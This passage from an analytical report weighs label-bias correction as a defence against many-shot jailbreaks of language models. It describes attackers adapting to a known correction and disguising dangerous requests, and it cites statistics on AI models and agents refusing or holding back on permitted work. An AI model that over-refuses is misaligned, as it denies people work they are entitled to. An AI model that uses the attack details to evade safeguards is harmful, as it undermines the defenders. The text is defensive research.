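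Using the correction as one layer among several is the most directly tested option, although none of the layers tested was a label-bias correction. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, the layered defence did best on both models, mostly because of the check on the answer. On Qwen with fixed prompts, the two input layers together allowed 18.3% of attacks, barely better than spotlighting alone, and adding the answer check lowered that to 9.7%. Input layers tend to fail on the same behaviours. On Qwen, the attacker beat the self-reminder on 73% of the behaviours on which it beat spotlighting. A label-bias correction works from the same manipulated prompt as those layers, so it would probably add more to a check on the answer than to another input defence.

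Their first design also counts against correcting only requests that look harmful. A classifier screened each request, and the defence acted only on those it flagged. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these made up 73% of all successful attacks.

The final design raised wrongful refusals on XSTest's safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, mostly because of the input layers.

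### A fair test

The uncorrected model with a lower threshold for refusing is both the simplest baseline and the hardest for a correction to beat. It might refuse whenever the log-odds exceed −1 instead of 0. Within a single prompt, a correction leaves the order of requests unchanged, so a well-chosen threshold could achieve the same result. Any advantage has to come from telling manipulated prompts apart from ordinary ones, so the test must include both.

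Suppose that in ordinary conversations a harmful request has log-odds of 3 and a harmless borderline one has −2. If an attack lowers the log-odds of every input by 6, including blank ones, the harmful request falls to −3. A threshold low enough to catch it would also refuse the borderline request in every ordinary conversation, whereas a correction that measures the drop on blank inputs would refuse only the harmful request. If the attack instead lowers only harmful requests, the correction measures no change and lets the harmful request through, but the lowered threshold still catches it. Comparing the two defences would show which case is closer to how attacks behave in practice.

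The two systems' attack success rates are comparable only if their over-refusal rates are the same. Otherwise the system that refuses more will usually look safer. In Zhang, Guan and colleagues' experiments, the set-up with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests. The over-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests the test uses. Seven existing defences in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' comparison flagged 4% to 6% of ordinary prompts, but between 3% and 55% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous. A test of a correction also needs harmless requests placed after the attacker's demonstrations, because that is where an inflated estimate of the bias would cause wrong refusals.

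The prompts should range from a few demonstrations to as many as fit in the model's context window. The experimenter also needs harmless text of the same lengths, because Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding alone can increase or decrease refusals. The same runs could also measure the interaction if the experimenter records the log-odds for blank inputs as well as real requests.

In a test of the defence, the attacker should know the correction's formula, the kind of reference input it uses and any cap on the shift. Running the same attacker without that knowledge, for the same number of attempts, would show how much the knowledge helps beyond persistence alone. A third run, in which the attacker also has the model's weights, would give a worst case. The experimenter should judge complete answers and continue the conversation after a refusal, because first-token scores don't measure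 what the model writes later.

Even without the correction, the model would have produced many of the refusals in such a test. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted a guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals and found that the guard's share was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending only on what text the guard could read. A test of label-bias correction can make the same separation by computing the decision on each prompt with and without the correction and counting the cases that change. The attacker must also get a separate chance to adapt to the baseline of a lowered threshold, because attacks designed only against the correction would make that baseline look stronger than it is.

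## What the correction costs helpful answers

The proposal's fourth premise is that subtracting the bias loses few good answers. The baseline that a correction has to beat is refusing at a lower threshold. One group of researchers built an adjustable threshold into a chat model and measured the effect of moving it, which gives a first idea of the loss.

### A threshold trained into the model

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Refusal Tokens*, 2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. They began every training response with a special token, one for refusals and another for everything else, so the trained model writes one of the two before it responds. It refused 97% of the time after the refusal token and answered 86% of the time after the other. The developer can make the model write the refusal token whenever that token's probability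 exceeds a threshold T, so changing T changes the refusal rate without retraining.

With two tokens, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 is the same as adding ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log-odds of refusal. Jain and colleagues therefore in effect tested a fixed shift on a chat model's own refusals, though not under attack.

The evaluation used CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline for safety or other reasons. The test set has 1,000 such requests and 379 "contrast" requests, which look similar but which the model should answer. The table shows the share of each type that the model refused.

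| Type of request | Normal sampling | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99.5% | 100% |
| Incomplete or based on a false premise | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Treats the model as a person | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Has no definite answer | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Contrast (should be answered) | 13.3% | 22.8% |

The lower threshold increased wrongful refusals by 9.5 percentage points. It increased refusals of unsafe requests by only half a point, because the model already refused nearly all of them.

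Better training data reduced wrong refusals more than any threshold did. When Jain and colleagues included about 1,000 answered contrast requests in the training data, the model wrongly refused 13.3% of the contrast requests in the test, down from 32.9% without them. It refused 99.5% of unsafe requests either way. In another experiment, they trained a model to refuse questions about recent events. Without contrast examples, it refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, which it had almost never refused before. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this.

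The threshold also controls only some of the model's refusals. When Jain and colleagues switched off the refusal token, the model still refused 63.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, down from 90.5%.

These results are now out of date. In August 2026, Jordan gave six commercial models 149 harmless prompts from CoCoNot, and none refused more than 1.3% of them. Later methods mostly change a model's internal state instead of adding a token. *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusts refusals on sensitive topics this way and uses another model to recognise refusals, because stock phrases no longer identify them reliably. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites follow-up work that trains refusal tokens for separate categories and derives steering directions from them. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits the model's weights. Before counting refusals of harmless prompts, it tunes all the methods it compares so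 that they refuse a similar share of harmful ones.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a correction raises the share of harmful requests refused from 90% to 95%. It also raises the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 3%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the correction catches 5 more of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and the correction refuses 1,998 more of those. That is about 400 extra false refusals for each extra harmful request caught. In general:

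extra false refusals per extra catch = ((1 − π) / π) × (ΔF / ΔD)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, ΔF is the rise in the false refusal rate and ΔD is the rise in the detection rate. When harmful requests are rare, the first factor, which is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, has the largest effect on the result. In a balanced test set that ratio is 1, so the same correction would appear to add 0.4 false refusals for each additional harmful request detected.

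The defender can improve the ratio by applying the correction only in suspicious contexts, where π is higher. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the first stage of one of Anthropic's screening systems flags about 5.5% of exchanges. Suppose a similar filter flags 5,500 of the 100,000 requests, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

| Where the correction applies | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra false refusals | False refusals per catch |
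|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 5 | 1,998 | 400 |
| Flagged requests, same error rates | 4.5 | 108 | 24 |
| Flagged requests, false refusals up 10 points instead of 2 | 4.5 | 541 | 120 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because a filter flags the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones, and a shift toward refusal makes the model refuse those first. The correction also cannot help with harmful requests that the filter misses, and the classifier in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment missed many.

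Anthropic's system avoids some wrongful refusals by escalating flagged exchanges instead of refusing them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little computation to read the model's internal state in every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't block the answer. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The previous version, which had no such first stage, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, gives the 0.05% as a rate over all production traffic, which is nearly the same when almost all traffic is harmless.

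Gating can greatly reduce refusals of permitted questions. When Yang and colleagues steered image-and-text models to refuse questions outside a chosen subject, steering every input raised refusals of permitted questions from 0% to 97%. With a learned gate and a training penalty for disturbing permitted questions, the rate was 0.5%. The models refused 95% of forbidden questions in both cases. But the permitted and forbidden questions came from different school subjects, which are much easier to tell apart than questions from a chemist and a poisoner.

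A correction that subtracts only the change from an ordinary prompt has a built-in gate, because it does nothing when the prompt has not changed the reading. It therefore makes answers less helpful for people whose prompts are supposed to change the reading.

### Examples that are meant to change the model

For example, a moderator on a social network might want help judging posts that use drug slang. A cautious model refuses to explain such posts 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. The moderator puts 40 worked cases in the prompt, each with a post, an explanation of the slang and the right decision under the network's policy. The log-odds of refusal fall by 4, to −3, and the model refuses 5% of the time. If the correction measures that fall accurately and reverses it, the model goes back to refusing 73% of the time, as if the moderator had given no examples.

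Replacing the cases with a written policy may not be good enough. Jordan needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would refuse, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write them. Only 10 of 100 questions were usable when Sol worked from a written specification, compared with 28 of 40 when it worked from examples of questions Opus 5 had declined and others it had answered. The yield from examples fell to 41 of 180 when Jordan also required more varied questions, but they still showed what Opus 5 would refuse better than the specification did.

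The reading of the model's tendency to refuse is one number, so if the moderator's prompt and an attacker's prompt both lower it by 4, both get the same correction. A more accurate reading does not help, because the moderator's examples really did lower that tendency. Telling the two prompts apart therefore requires information besides the reading.

One possible way to tell legitimate examples from an attack is by who wrote them. If the moderator's employer puts the examples in the operator's instructions, the defender can include them in the ordinary prompt C₀ and subtract only the change that the user's text causes. The examples then keep their effect, and a many-shot attack in the user's message still triggers the correction. This approach fails when a user pastes in legitimate examples, because the correction removes their effect too. It also fails when an attacker opens a developer account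 and writes the operator's instructions, because the correction then leaves the attacker's examples alone.

A defender could also use subject matter to tell legitimate examples from manipulation. The moderator's examples should make the model more willing to discuss drug slang, but not more willing to explain how to culture a pathogen. With a separate panel of reference requests for each subject, the defender could check whether refusals fall in subjects where the examples give no reason for it. No published experiment seems to have tried this, and the check would miss an attacker who only wants answers about drugs.

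Asking people to state their purpose is no solution with the models that *Defensive Refusal Bias* tested. Across its 2,390 requests from network defenders, they refused 21.8% of those that mentioned being authorised and 11.6% of those that did not. When a request also contained a word such as "exploit", the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%. People may mention authorisation mainly when their request sounds bad, but the difference does not come only from that, because removing the statement from the same tasks lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models apparently treated a true justification as a sign of manipulation. (Fine-tuning may avoid this whole problem, since Ackerman and Panickssery's model resisted attacks and still learned new tasks from examples.)

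### Who gets refused

The same study shows how unevenly refusals fall. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% hides large differences between tasks:

- 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them
- 34.3% for malware analysis
- 22.7% for vulnerability assessment
- 18.9% for incident response
- 0% for log analysis

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, and the counts include vague answers as well as outright refusals, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would refuse. The differences between tasks matter more here, because a uniform shift of 1 in log-odds would raise a refusal rate of 43.8% to 68%, but a rate of 0.1% to only 0.3%. People who harden systems or analyse malware would be refused more often, while most other users would never notice the correction. An attacker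 can switch to a model without safeguards.

Jordan's measurements from August 2026 show that current models hardly ever refuse the older test prompts. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model itself refused. FalseReject is a newer collection of 1,187 harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, harder subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
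| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

A defence tested only on XSTest, as many are, can therefore seem to add almost no over-refusal. SafeEnd's small increases in over-refusal were measured on XSTest and a similar older set. The table also leaves out Anthropic's separate filter, which blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts before Opus 5 could finish an answer. Across all the prompts Jordan tried, harmful ones included, the filter accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. Correcting the chat model's log-odds would not change the filter's decisions.

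Specialists still meet far higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in matched sets of three, which differed in how dangerous the target protein was. For the harmless human proteins, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6%, GPT-5.5 57.9% and Grok 4.20 3.0%. Refusals also affect people working on safety. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models as screeners of biological sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences while Opus 4.8 declined 18. They declined more of the toxin-like sequences (57 and 71 respectively), which a screener most needs to assess.

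AI agents that act on a user's behalf also err toward holding back. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents at work would go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and were not many-shot attacks. Still, a general shift toward refusal could at most eliminate the 1.0% error rate, and would increase the 28.1% rate. An agent that holds back may also leave the job unfinished, whereas a person whose request is refused can rephrase it.

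### When over-refusal is a fair price

Four hundred false refusals are worth accepting if the one harmful answer they prevent would have helped someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic made roughly this argument about Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Besides dangerous and ambiguous requests, it blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, because skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

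Blocking a request also reduced helpfulness less than a refusal would have, because the request went to a less capable model that could still answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* says that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, defends that rate by arguing that users would otherwise have had the weaker model all the time. However, some subjects were affected far more than the average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

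Some of the false alarms were avoidable. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It says the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous research requests. As in Jain and colleagues' experiment, better examples of the boundary reduced false alarms in a way that moving a threshold could not. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. The filter cannot block harmful requests from users who move to a less guarded model.

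I think the argument from severity shows why stopping a dangerous request matters, but not that a stricter setting stops more of them. Weidener and colleagues found that the refusal rate for harmless protein requests rose from 33.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Both versions refused all of the most dangerous protein requests, and all 15 requests in a separate set with no legitimate purpose, so the stricter version could not improve on these. Anthropic could fairly reply that these requests were undisguised, and that a wide margin is meant for disguised ones. Testing that would require attacks that disguise dangerous requests.

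#### A threshold for each category

Let H be the harm of one harmful answer, measured in wrongful refusals. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, answering has an expected cost of p × H and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is better when

p > 1 / (1 + H)

If H is 10, as it might be for a rude joke, the model should refuse when p is above about 9%. If H is 10,000, it should refuse when p is above 0.01%, which in a field such as virology could mean refusing nearly everyone. A single threshold or shift therefore can't suit both categories. If a blocked user gets a weaker model's answer and so loses only a tenth as much, H is ten times larger and the threshold is about ten times lower.

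The rule needs accurate probabilities, which confidence calibration is meant to provide. Jain and colleagues' refusal probabilities differed from actual refusal rates by an average of 27 percentage points, and by 23 after temperature scaling. Even accurate refusal probabilities would measure how likely the model is to refuse rather than how likely the request is to be harmful.

Anthropic already varies its strictness by subject. It reported that Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests in ordinary policy areas, and in September 2026 it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable there. Greater strictness usually means refusing more harmless requests too. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

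It is less clear whether different kinds of refusal can be adjusted separately within one model. Jain and colleagues trained a token for each of CoCoNot's five categories and lowered the threshold for two of them to 0.1. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one category and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrongful refusals of contrast requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same requests they used to report results, which inflates the result, and neither category was safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct internal directions for eleven kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced almost the same trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusal.

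In practice, a label-bias correction could use a separate reference panel and a separate cap on the shift for each category. The defender might fully correct any fall in refusals about pathogens, but allow examples to lower refusals about drug slang by as much as 4. The moderator's 40 cases would then work as intended, but an attacker's 40 cases about drug slang would work too, and the defender would have to accept this in advance. The defender would also need a classifier to assign each request to a category, and an attacker who disguised a question about pathogens as one about slang would get the more lenient cap for slang.
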